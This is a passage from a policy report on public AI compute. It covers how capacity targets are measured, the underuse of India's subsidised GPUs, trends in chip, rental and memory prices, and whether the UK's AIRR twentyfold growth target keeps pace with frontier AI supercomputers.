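This reply is right about precision, because judging an AI machine by its 64-bit speed would badly understate what it can do. But it does not justify counting a speedup from sparsity that most users never get, or treating peak speed as working speed. At the 4 × 10^14 operations per second that a chip of this class sustains in practice, all of Isambard-AI would deliver about 2.2 exaFLOP/s, so a researcher who plans a project from the headline figure will overestimate its speed by a factor of ten. Isambard-AI is still a powerful machine, and its peak is no more inflated than those of its rivals.

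### Memory, networks and benchmarks

Much of the gap between peak and working speed comes from moving data. A model with 35 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, fills 70 gigabytes. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a single H100 running this model has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory, at about 3.35 terabytes a second. It can therefore produce at most 48 tokens a second for a single user. The arithmetic, about two operations per parameter for each token, uses only a third of 1% of the chip's 16-bit peak.

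Doubling the chip's memory speed would nearly double this user's output, but doubling its arithmetic speed would not increase it. Operators can use each read of the model to answer many users at once, but every extra conversation takes up memory. A target in FLOP/s does not include memory size or speed, so a government could meet it with chips poorly suited to running large models.

A FLOP/s total also ignores the network between chips. AIwire points out that the combined speed of the world's 7.2 billion smartphones far exceeds that of any supercomputer, but nobody could train a model on them. The total leaves out storage too. Isambard-AI's designers specified about 25 petabytes of fast storage, partly because AI jobs often read huge numbers of small files.

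A benchmark run on the whole machine tests all these parts together. LINPACK does this for 64-bit work, and a newer version called HPL-MxP allows mixed precision, which is closer to AI work. Neither involves training or running an AI model, and a supplier can tune a machine to do well on a known test. The roadmap promises a better option, a "Living Benchmarks Library" of real research workloads, so that future purchases are based on actual needs and "not theoretical metrics". Its 420 AI exaFLOPS target is itself a theoretical metric, but the government could keep it as a headline target and also publish how fast each new machine completes a few jobs from the library.

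### Hours, money, megawatts and projects

GPU-hours come closer to what users receive, but they don't specify the chip. In India's tenders, the lowest bid for an hour was ₹57 on an Intel Gaudi 2 and ₹168 on an AMD MI300X, according to Business Standard, and ₹323 on an Nvidia B200, according to veda.ng. If prices are a rough guide to usefulness, an hour on a B200 is worth nearly six times as much as an hour on a Gaudi 2. The usefulness of an hour also depends on the terms of access. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, told Singh that a seven-day cap on leases creates "real operational risk" for companies adapting existing models, since a job that overruns may lose its chips.

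Finance ministries control money, and a target in money shows what a government has given up to provide compute. But the headline sum may exclude running costs. For the next AIRR supercomputer, DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection* mentions that "additional budget" may cover operations. Donations are harder to value. NSF estimates that companies gave the NAIRR pilot about $100 million in kind over its first two years, but veda.ng notes that nobody audits this figure as they would public spending. A dollar of cloud credit probably costs the donor less than a dollar, especially if the chips would otherwise be idle.

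Megawatts are useful for planning grid connections, and nobody can inflate them by changing the numerical precision. The UK government forecasts that the country will need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, so 106,000 of its chips would need a little under 100 megawatts, less than 2% of the forecast. Most of the 6 gigawatts will be private, so the UK could reach that figure without adding any shared capacity for researchers.

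NAIRR mainly reports projects. By August 2026 its portal listed 840 research projects and 85 classroom awards. The number of projects is the only one of the six units that counts users directly, but it doesn't show how much computing each of them received. India's 237 subsidised projects average about 39,000 GPU-hours each, enough to run 54 GPUs for a month. Sarvam AI reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, which is nearly 18 million GPU-hours, or more than 450 times that average. A programme that counts projects would count Sarvam's once, and could double its total by halving every grant.

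### How many of India's chips are in use?

The figure of 7,418 GPUs in use comes from a letter that IndiaAI, the agency running the mission, sent to its cloud providers. According to the letter, providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, the programme had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. The Economic Times reported the letter, and veda.ng advises treating its numbers as press reports until the ministry publishes them. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026), which appears to be a March summary of the same story, also puts the share in use at a fifth.

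A month earlier, *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, had put the number "in use" twice as high, at 15,114 out of about 40,000. This figure probably counts assigned GPUs, since it is 38% of the total, the same share that the letter gives for assigned chips.

About 25,700 of the committed GPUs were not in use. Four fifths of those had no assigned user, and the rest were assigned to users who were not running them. Some of the unassigned chips may not have been installed yet. In mid-2025, two of the ten providers selected by then had not deployed any, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*.

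telecomlive attributes the rest to slow allocation and users' lack of money, since even a subsidised user pays at least 60% of the bill. Takshashila Institution suspects bureaucracy. A researcher needs an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with five or more citations each) or an equivalent record, and a committee reviews any request above 5,000 GPU-hours, which is equivalent to running 30 chips for about a week.

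Officials now seem to consider weak demand the main problem. In October 2026 they told Business Standard that providers would be allowed to sell GPU time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. This should help the providers, but it won't speed up approvals for Indian researchers. The government's plan to buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs could also make the statistics harder to interpret, because providers could report those chips as fully sold even if no researcher was using them.

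The total number of chips has reportedly grown since the letter, reaching 62,000 in June 2026, with a goal of 200,000 (*MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*). Nearly 14,000 GPUs would now have to be running to keep the share in use at 22%. If the number in use has not grown, the share has fallen to 12%.

The utilisation rate can't be calculated reliably from the 9.3 million GPU-hours that the government reported in August. Sarvam's reported grant alone is almost twice as large, so the total must leave out at least some of the big model-building projects. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, an undated page on the compute portal, lists ₹13.26 billion in allocated subsidies. Dividing that by 9.3 million hours gives about ₹1,400 an hour, but the average subsidy should be around ₹46. Most of the subsidised computing therefore seems to be missing from the official count, and calculating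 the rate would require the providers' own usage records.

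## How have the prices of AI chips and computing time moved?

Planners can measure the price of AI compute in at least four ways. They can look at the purchase price of a chip, the computing speed that a dollar spent on chips buys (price-performance), or the hourly rate a cloud company charges for use of a chip. They can also look at the full cost of a working system, which includes servers, networking, storage, a building, electricity and staff as well as chips. In 2026 some of these measures rose while others fell.

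### What a chip costs

Nvidia doesn't publish standard prices for most of its AI chips. Epoch AI uses reported deals, executives' statements and the value of orders to estimate what buyers paid. It estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13% in two years.

That fall may have stopped. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found single H100 cards on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026. Spheron rents out GPUs, so it has some interest in making buying look expensive, and single cards usually cost more than bulk orders. Even so, there is no sign that the H100, released in 2022, had become cheap.

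Each new generation of AI chips costs more than the last. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but it is about 200 times as fast.

### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the total peak speed of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The result is an average across chips, weighted by spending. If buyers spent half their money on H100s and half on a chip with 1.76 times as much speed per dollar, the quarter's price-performance would be 1.38 times the H100's.

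To compare chips rated at different precisions, the group multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An 8-bit operation therefore counts twice as much as a 4-bit one, so quoting a chip's speed at a lower precision doesn't raise its score the way it raises a figure in AI exaFLOPS.

By this measure, price-performance grew by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the speed a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%, which is the better figure for a budget set in cash.

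Speed per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more speed per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. A planner who extended the earlier trend in mid-2024 would have missed nearly all of the improvement that followed.

Almost all of the improvement in price-performance came from switching chips. The H100's price-performance improved by only about 8% a year over the same period, so a government that had committed to one chip model would have gained little by waiting.

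The 49% figure covers the chip but not the server around it, and it uses peak speeds. It also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, because for most of the period they didn't sell them to anyone else. At that price, which no ministry could get, Google's TPU v6e gives nearly six times as much speed per dollar as an H100. Pricing chips this way raises the level of the series but doesn't seem to inflate its growth. Counting only Nvidia's A100, H100/H200, GB200 and GB300, price-performance rose about 2.8-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, compared with 2.5-fold for all chips.

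A more serious limit is that the data stop in December 2025, just before server prices jumped. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still shows the same 49% estimate. Our World in Data's (2026) chart of GPU price-performance uses Epoch AI's data, so it is not an independent check.

### The H100's hourly price

Rental prices depend on contract length. A customer renting "on demand" can stop at any time and normally pays more for that option. The prices below, in dollars per GPU-hour, come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

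| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Q2 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Q4 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
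| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, gets the contract prices from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The ranges cover the middle half of the answers. The composite index averages prices from many cloud companies every hour and gives the largest companies more weight.

Between October 2025 and March 2026 the midpoint of the one-year range rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, while the composite index fell 1%. Posted prices may not reflect a shortage because, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, cloud companies usually keep their on-demand price fixed for months, so when demand rises the chips sell out before the price changes. A government watching only the composite index in March 2026 would have concluded that the market was steady, although half the providers SemiAnalysis asked could not supply even 64 H100s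 or H200s. Some customers were renewing contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals and sells price data, so it gains from a busy market, but the sold-out listings are hard to explain without a real shortage.

Prices stayed high into the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed rentals at $2.74 on 16 October, up 4.6% in a month. That index covers "neoclouds", the smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. The median advertised on-demand price was $3.53, based on only 36 listings. Nebius, a large neocloud, raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

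Rental prices rose much more for newer chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked the prices that 75 providers posted between October 2024 and November 2026. The median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released since 2024 and from $1.35 to $1.60 for the group that includes the H100, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. The mix of listings changes from month to month, which probably explains why the oldest chips were initially more expensive than the middle group. It also makes the size of each change doubtful, though the direction fits the other evidence.

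By late November, reports disagreed about whether AI chip rents had begun to fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that SpaceX, which rents out part of its data centres, cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. But Сизов (2026), summarising TechCrunch's reporting in the Ukrainian article *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, describes only a small, one-off dip in the on-demand market. Over the previous three months, the hourly rent for a B200, a Blackwell chip, had risen from $6.38 to $8.92 on Ornn's index and from $5.52 to $6.62 on SemiAnalysis' index.

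The indexes are better evidence than one company's price cut because they draw on many sellers. Even after the cut, SpaceX's price was still above both indexes. But the two indexes differ by about a third for the same chip in the same week, so no single quoted rental price deserves much confidence.

### The memory shortage

AI servers need high-bandwidth memory to feed data to their accelerators and conventional DRAM for their ordinary processors. NAND Research (2026) reports that the three main memory manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, shifted production towards high-bandwidth memory, which left less capacity for conventional DRAM. SK Hynix had found buyers for all of its 2026 output by October 2025.

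Memory prices rose fast. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for DDR5, the DRAM used in most new servers, would rise about fivefold year on year in the first quarter of 2026. Thomas's *How UK Organisations Can Protect Themselves From the Memory and Chip Shortage* cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that DRAM contract prices rose 90% to 95% in that quarter alone. TrendForce had first predicted 55% to 60%, and raised its estimate within four weeks.

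According to Deloitte, memory makes up about a quarter of the component cost of a high-end AI server rack. If memory doubles in price and nothing else changes, the components cost about 25% more. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised their prices by much more than their component costs rose, and it thinks they did so to protect their profit margins against further cost increases. Some cloud operators then delayed or abandoned new data centres, which reduced the supply of chips to rent.

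Universities and research centres that run their own machines were exposed to the same increases. Constellation Research's *Memory price surge may crimp on-premise AI, data center deployments* (2026) reported in January that suppliers planned to pass memory costs on to customers. UBCO IT's *Rising Memory Costs and Supply Delays* warns staff at the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus in Canada that many suppliers now hold their quotes for only two weeks. It asks departments to approve purchases quickly, because a new quote could mean higher costs and delays, and offers to help them find cheaper configurations. In Britain, quotes that used to last 30 days now expire after 14 or seven, according to Thomas.

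The Canadian warning concerns departmental purchases, so it is weak evidence about national supercomputers. It is unclear whether any national centre had to accept a smaller machine. But a public tender takes months, and a supplier who can't predict the price of memory two weeks ahead will probably either charge extra for the risk or insist on a clause allowing the price to change. The purchase of the new Edinburgh supercomputer took place while memory prices were this unpredictable.

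The memory shortage may take years to ease. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* points to the time it takes to build new memory factories. Deloitte expects memory to account for 36% of the largest cloud companies' data-centre investment in 2027, up from about 30% in 2026. TrendForce's experience suggests treating such forecasts as rough guides.

### What a working system costs

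There is no good public data series for the full cost of a running system, only figures for individual machines. Isambard-AI's £225 million comes to about £41,300 (roughly $52,000) per chip, at a time when an H100 cost about $28,000. Raffel assumes C$100,000 (roughly US$70,000) for each B200 in a complete Canadian system, about twice the likely price of the chip. As a rule of thumb, then, a public machine costs around twice as much as its chips.

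Very large private buyers may pay less per chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the hardware for xAI's Colossus cost $7 billion for 200,000 chips. That is $35,000 per chip, only about a quarter more than the price of the chip alone, but it excludes the building.

Electricity is a smaller cost than hardware. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, so at full load and an assumed price of 20p per kilowatt-hour, its power would cost just under £9 million a year. Over five years that is about a fifth of what the machine cost. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of leading AI supercomputers per watt improved by 34% a year between 2019 and 2025, while their speed per dollar improved by 49% a year. If these trends continue and electricity prices hold steady, power will slowly become a larger share of the cost of computing.

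*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100-megawatt commercial data centre in the United States, worth about $10 billion over its life. Doubling the price of electricity would cut that value by $441 million, and opening a year late would cut it by $543 million. Most of the cost of delay is lost sales, which a free research service doesn't have. The model therefore probably overstates the financial cost to a government of opening late, though researchers would still go a year without the machine.

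### Why the prices move in different directions

A new chip can cost more than an old one but less per operation. A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and, by Epoch AI's figures, gives 1.76 times as much speed per dollar, so each operation costs 43% less. The GB200's price must therefore be about 1.4 times the H100's (2.5 ÷ 1.76), or about $37,000.

The rent for an AI chip depends more on how scarce chips are than on what the chip cost. Someone who bought an H100 in 2023 can charge whatever customers will now pay, regardless of the purchase price. When a shortage made memory expensive and delayed new data centres, existing chips faced less competition and their rents rose. According to SemiAnalysis, most people in the industry had thought until late 2025 that H100 rents would instead drop sharply as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived.

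Scarcity also lets cloud companies keep part of the gain from better chips. Nebius's October prices are $8.50 for a B200 and $4.50 for an H100. If the B200 is about 2.5 times as fast, renting it saves about 25% per operation, compared with 43% for buying the newer generation.

The price of using a finished AI model has moved differently from the prices of chips and computing time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks had been falling five- to tenfold a year. In 2026 token prices fell sharply while GPU rents rose, and *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. This has greatly benefited researchers who only need answers from an existing model, but a ministry that used token prices to forecast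 the cost of a supercomputer would be badly wrong.

### Why public buyers pay a different price

Most AI chips are priced in dollars, while most public budgets are in other currencies. The price of an H100 fell by $4,000 between 2023 and 2025, but a 15% rise in the dollar would have cancelled the saving for a buyer paying in another currency. Low wages and cheap land do little to offset this because, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, computing equipment costs about the same everywhere and accounts for most of the capital cost of a data centre.

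Export rules can change the price much more. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to stay within American limits on chip performance. In Epoch AI's data, H20 buyers paid roughly three times as much as H100 buyers for the same speed.

The rules can lower prices for other countries by moving demand elsewhere. In November 2026, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to data centres serving Chinese users, and some cloud companies dropped their Chinese customers. Сизов reports that the head of one of these companies, General Compute, estimated that perhaps a gigawatt of capacity could return to the market, but did not expect a glut. The rule might still affect a public programme indirectly, because Indian providers that sold a lot of their spare GPU time to Chinese companies could need American licences for their next chips.

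Public buyers also compete with much larger customers. According to SemiAnalysis, AI developers sign four- or five-year contracts for 50 or 100 megawatts. Fifty megawatts is ten times what Isambard-AI draws and enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. By the spring of 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Sellers could ask for longer contracts and larger advance payments, which public spending rules may not allow. Longer commitments didn't always earn a discount. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the on-demand price to secure chips for later.

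A government can also pay less than the market price, as India seems to have done. Its first bids averaged ₹116 per GPU-hour, or roughly $1.35 to $1.40. Its minister compared this with a world price of $2.50 to $3, which was close to the on-demand price of an H100 in early 2025. One-year contracts cost $1.80 to $2.10, so the discount against those was about 30% rather than more than half. India's average also included weaker chips, so the real discount was probably smaller still. The companies bid while rents were falling, and new bidders may not offer the same terms.

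### Which trends are steady enough to plan on?

The growth in price-performance is the most useful trend for a planner, provided the plan runs for several years and the government can choose the newest chips. Over four years, annual growth of 36% to 66% compounds to between 3.4 and 7.6 times as much speed per dollar. That range reflects only how well a smooth line fits the data up to 2025. It doesn't account for higher memory prices, so the lower half seems the safer assumption until there are figures for 2026. The trend also doesn't predict the gain in any single year, which may be 6% or 100%.

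Energy efficiency has improved steadily enough that planners can use the trend to plan a site's power supply. Assuming that a system costs about twice as much as its chips is good enough for a first estimate, though that ratio is based on very few machines.

The price of a particular chip changes slowly. The US task force that designed NAIRR based its 2023 budget on recent costs. This would have been fairly accurate for the price of an H100, which fell by only 13% over the next two years, but a budget based on recent costs would have badly underestimated how much computing the money could buy by 2025.

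Rental prices change too unevenly to extrapolate. The price of one-year H100 contracts fell by about 23% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2024. A planner who extended that trend would have expected to pay about $1.40 an hour in April 2026, but the middle of the actual range was $2.40.

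## Does a fixed number of chips or a fixed computing speed keep its meaning?

In June 2020 the world's largest AI supercomputer was Summit, an American government machine with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which was 57 times as fast, according to figures from Pilz and colleagues. A computer with Summit's chips would have finished the same job in the same time in either year, but it would have gone from being the fastest in the world to being less than 2% as fast as the leader.

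Whether a fixed target keeps its meaning therefore depends on what the government wants it to preserve. That may be the work users can do, such as training a model of a certain quality or analysing a certain number of medical scans. It may be the country's position relative to other countries' public programmes. Or the government may want its researchers to stay close to the frontier, meaning the world's largest AI systems, nearly all of which now belong to private companies.

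The UK government hasn't said whether its target of 420 AI exaFLOPS is meant to meet the country's need for computing work or to secure its position relative to other countries. It models demand in terms of the work to be done, but it also talks about a global race.

### The work users can do

A fixed computing speed largely preserves the ability to run existing work. If a machine sustains the same speed at the same precision, a job of 10^24 operations takes as long in 2030 as it did in 2025. The main threat is a growing number of users, since each then gets a smaller share.

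A fixed number of chips is less definite because it doesn't specify what replaces them when they wear out. Speed stays the same if the operator keeps the old chips or replaces them with identical ones, but it rises a lot if the operator always installs the newest. Pilz and colleagues found that the chips in leading AI supercomputers became 1.6 times as fast each year, or about ten times as fast in five years. AI chips in general improved more slowly, by 1.38 times a year for 16-bit work, or fivefold in five years. A promise to keep 5,448 chips running could therefore mean anything from today's speed to about ten times that speed in five years.

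Neither kind of promise allows for users whose work grows. A group that adapts the best available models may need more memory and arithmetic for each new one. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A laboratory that tried to train models at a constant fraction of that scale would quickly use up any fixed allocation.

### Twentyfold growth against the frontier

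AIRR's target is to grow twentyfold in five years, or 1.82-fold a year. Whether that keeps up with the frontier depends on how fast the frontier grows.

The most detailed estimate comes from Pilz and colleagues, who compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They found candidates through automated web searches, company announcements and existing rankings, then checked each by hand. They included systems that had AI chips on a single campus and, when they opened, at least 1% of the speed of the largest system at the time. They calculated growth from the 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest when they opened, using peak 16-bit speed without sparsity.

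The speed of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year (90% confidence interval: 2.4 to 2.7), doubling about every nine months. More chips and faster chips contributed about equally to this growth.

At that pace, the leaders would grow roughly a hundredfold in five years. If AIRR grows twentyfold over the same period, its size relative to theirs would fall to about a fifth of its starting level, with a range of a quarter to a seventh across the confidence interval.

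A fifth is probably too high, partly because the UK counts its AI exaFLOPS at 8 bits. When Pilz and colleagues measured each system at its fastest available precision, the performance of the leading company machines grew about 3-fold a year. Five years of growth at that rate is 243-fold, which would leave AIRR with about a twelfth of its starting relative size.

Growth at the frontier also seems to have sped up. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It estimates that the capacity of the largest site grew 3.3-fold a year between August 2024 and May 2026, doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would grow 391-fold in five years, and AIRR's size relative to the largest site would fall to about a twentieth of its starting value.

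This newer estimate is based on only ten record-setting observations over less than two years. When Epoch AI varied the data at random to allow for errors, the estimated growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. AIRR would keep almost a third of its relative size at the low end of that range and less than a hundredth at the high end.

Planned construction gives a rough check. The largest site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. This is growth of only 2.7-fold a year, because Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than the current leader until the second half of 2027. At that rate, AIRR would keep about a seventh of its relative size. Large projects often open late, which would slow growth further, so a seventh seems a better estimate than a twentieth.

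Electricity could also slow the growth of the largest sites. Pilz and colleagues project that, if current trends continue, the largest single system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expect companies to respond by training models across several sites at once. The largest site would then no longer be a good measure of the frontier, and AIRR could fall further behind than a comparison with that site suggests.

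The table compares three commitments after five years if new chips get 1.6 times as fast each year. The last three columns give the programme's relative size as a percentage of its starting value.

| Commitment | Computing speed | Against leading public systems (1.9-fold a year) | Against all leading systems (2.5-fold) | Against the largest data centre (3.3-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 1× | 4% | 1% | 0.3% |
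| Keep the same number of chips, always the newest | 10× | 42% | 11% | 3% |
| Increase speed twentyfold | 20× | 81% | 20% | 5% |

Even a fixed number of the newest chips falls further behind the frontier, because companies also buy more chips every year. AIRR's target does better than either fixed commitment, but it is still far too low to keep pace with the frontier. To do so from a start of 21 AI exaFLOPS, AIRR would need about 2,000 by 2030 at the 2.5-fold rate and about 8,200 at the 3.3-fold rate.

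If the UK meets its 2030 target, all of AIRR's sites together will have the computing power of about 106,000 H100s. The largest private site, Colossus, had roughly 100,000 in September 2024, almost six years earlier.

### Position among public programmes

AIRR would keep up with other governments' systems much better than with companies' systems. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, while the leading systems owned by governments and universities grew 1.9-fold. At 1.82-fold a year, AIRR would nearly keep pace with the public group, and after five years its size relative to that group would be 81% of what it was at the start.

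That result is quite uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for public growth is 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold a year, so AIRR could nearly double its relative size or lose about 60% of it. The data also end in March 2025, before several governments began building the AI machines they had announced.

Public systems' share of the total computing speed in the dataset fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% by 2025. The share owned by companies rose from under 40% to about 80%, with the rest in mixed ownership. In March 2025 the fastest public machine, El Capitan, had 22% of Colossus's speed. It cost about $600 million, less than a tenth of what Colossus cost.

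The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so a single large addition could change the shares noticeably. But governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so most of the missing capacity is probably private, and the public share may well have fallen further than the dataset indicates.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Kanishka Narayan, 2026), a junior minister's written answer to parliament, gives AIRR's chip counts for three dates. In July 2024 neither of AIRR's two machines was fully running, although about 400 chips at Dawn were open to early users. Both were in operation by July 2025, and neither had gained any chips by April 2026.

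At a steady growth rate towards the target, AIRR would have grown by 57% in those nine months. Each new supercomputer adds a lot of capacity at once, so a year without growth doesn't show that the programme will miss its target, but it does mean that AIRR has to grow faster in the remaining years. AIRR has about 22 AI exaFLOPS now and has to slightly more than double every year to reach 420 by the end of 2030.

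When AIRR launched, Isambard-AI had 1.8% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI, and Isambard-AI's share had fallen to 0.36%. A machine of Isambard-AI's size that opened today would be too small for the Pilz dataset.

The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by their speed on LINPACK, shows a much gentler decline. Isambard-AI, which scored 216.5 petaFLOP/s, ranked 11th in both June and November 2025. By November 2026 it had fallen to 15th, and Dawn had fallen from 92nd to 117th in the same year, as Salmon reports. The list was changing unusually slowly by then. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems that November, the fewest ever, and the top ten had not changed since June.

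Isambard-AI can rank 15th in the TOP500 and still be a 275th of the size of the largest data centre because the two comparisons cover different machines. Owners choose whether to submit a system to the TOP500, and companies have little reason to interrupt paying work to run its LINPACK test. LINPACK also does not capture differences in low-precision speed. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar LINPACK scores, but Pilz and colleagues put Eagle's 8-bit speed at nearly seven times Fugaku's, because Fugaku has no GPUs. A TOP500 rank is therefore a fair guide to how a country's scientific computing compares with other countries', but a very poor measure of how close the country is to the AI frontier.

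The TOP500 also ranks individual machines, so a country can add research computing while its older machines fall down the list. Sunrise, a newer British research computer at Culham in Oxfordshire, was 67th in the June 2026 list, well above Dawn.

### Better algorithms

The hardware figures leave out how efficiently people use the hardware. Algorithmic efficiency refers to how much computing is needed to reach a given result. Researchers improve it with better model designs, training data and training methods, all of which can be used with chips a university already has.

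*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many AI tests on a common scale to compare models from different years. It estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model takes 29 days to train, an equally good one would take about 5 days on the same chips a year later, and under 20 hours the year after that.

A fixed machine therefore becomes more useful for many AI tasks, and this gain may exceed the gain from the hardware upgrades governments are paying for. A sixfold gain each year compounds to nearly 7,800-fold over five years, compared with 20-fold for AIRR's speed. That figure is not a safe basis for planning, because a rate measured over a few years may not last. Even at half that rate, threefold a year, the five-year gain would be 243-fold.

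Better algorithms also explain part of the falling cost of running trained models. Epoch AI estimates that this cost falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Better chips and competition also lower it, so these figures overstate what a fixed machine gains from software alone.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of its training compute have usually been too high.

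All of Isambard-AI, sustaining about 2.2 exaFLOP/s, would take about 17 months to perform 10^26 operations. An AIRR twenty times as fast would take less than a month. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take all of Isambard-AI about seven years.

The sum does not show that a British university could have built one of these models. It assumes one project has the whole machine and counts only the final training run, but companies also use computing for experiments, preparing data and serving customers. Above all, a university would need Anthropic's methods, and companies keep many of their best methods secret.

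### Why efficiency does not restore position

A programme's useful AI capacity depends on its computing speed multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If AIRR's speed grows 1.82-fold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, its useful capacity grows about 11-fold a year. The leading companies' algorithms improve by the same factor, and their computing speed grows 2.5-fold a year, so their useful capacity grows 15-fold. Because the sixfold gain cancels out, AIRR's capacity relative to theirs still falls to a fifth of its starting level after five years.

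That assumes everyone learns of new methods at the same time. If universities learn of them a year late, their methods are one-sixth as efficient, and the gap in useful capacity is six times the gap in hardware. Open publication helps researchers with small machines most, because they cannot make up for poor methods by adding chips.

Some users also gain less than others. The sixfold figure refers to general AI ability, so a group that trains small models on specialised data may see less improvement. A climate scientist who runs an established simulation on the same machine gets none of the gain until somebody rewrites the code or replaces it with an AI model, so a fixed speed keeps roughly its original meaning for that user.

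Companies have used better algorithms to build more capable models rather than to cut their computing, so their training runs kept growing fivefold a year even as efficiency improved. Academic users may do the same if they have the chance. A national machine could then feel more crowded each year even though every old job on it needed less computing than before.

### Does academic research need to track the frontier?

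If most users mainly want small clusters, as Davies and Vipra's interviewees thought, they probably lose nothing when a company buys another million chips. They care about whether the shared machine can run their jobs and how long they have to wait.

Many kinds of research need a machine of a certain minimum size, but that minimum is often small compared with a national machine. A group studying a trained model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, needs a terabyte of memory to hold the model. Thirteen H100s provide that, though a working service needs extra memory. Isambard-AI could hold hundreds of copies. Models would have to grow enormously before it could not run one, even if it became small relative to other machines.

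In *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025), the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, applies similar reasoning to national infrastructure rather than university research, starting from a purpose and asking how much computing is enough for it. It estimates that the UK has about 3% of the world's computing power and argues that the country "cannot and should not" race to train frontier models. It thinks most of the economic benefit will come from using AI widely in health, education and government. That also takes a lot of computing, so the institute still wants far more data centres.

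Anton Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, is more critical of governments that build without a purpose. He describes four levels a country might aim for: running AI for sensitive or critical services, running all the AI it uses, training specialised models, and training frontier models. Each level needs a different amount of computing, and sometimes different chips. A specialised training run may need a small number of the newest chips, while older ones are good enough for much everyday use. Leicht finds that most mid-sized countries are planning 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents without aiming at any of the four levels.

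AIRR's target is at the bottom of that range. As a shared research machine, AIRR could train specialised models and run sensitive ones, and neither job depends on its share of the world's chips. Leicht's argument suggests that the government should work out how much computing those jobs need.

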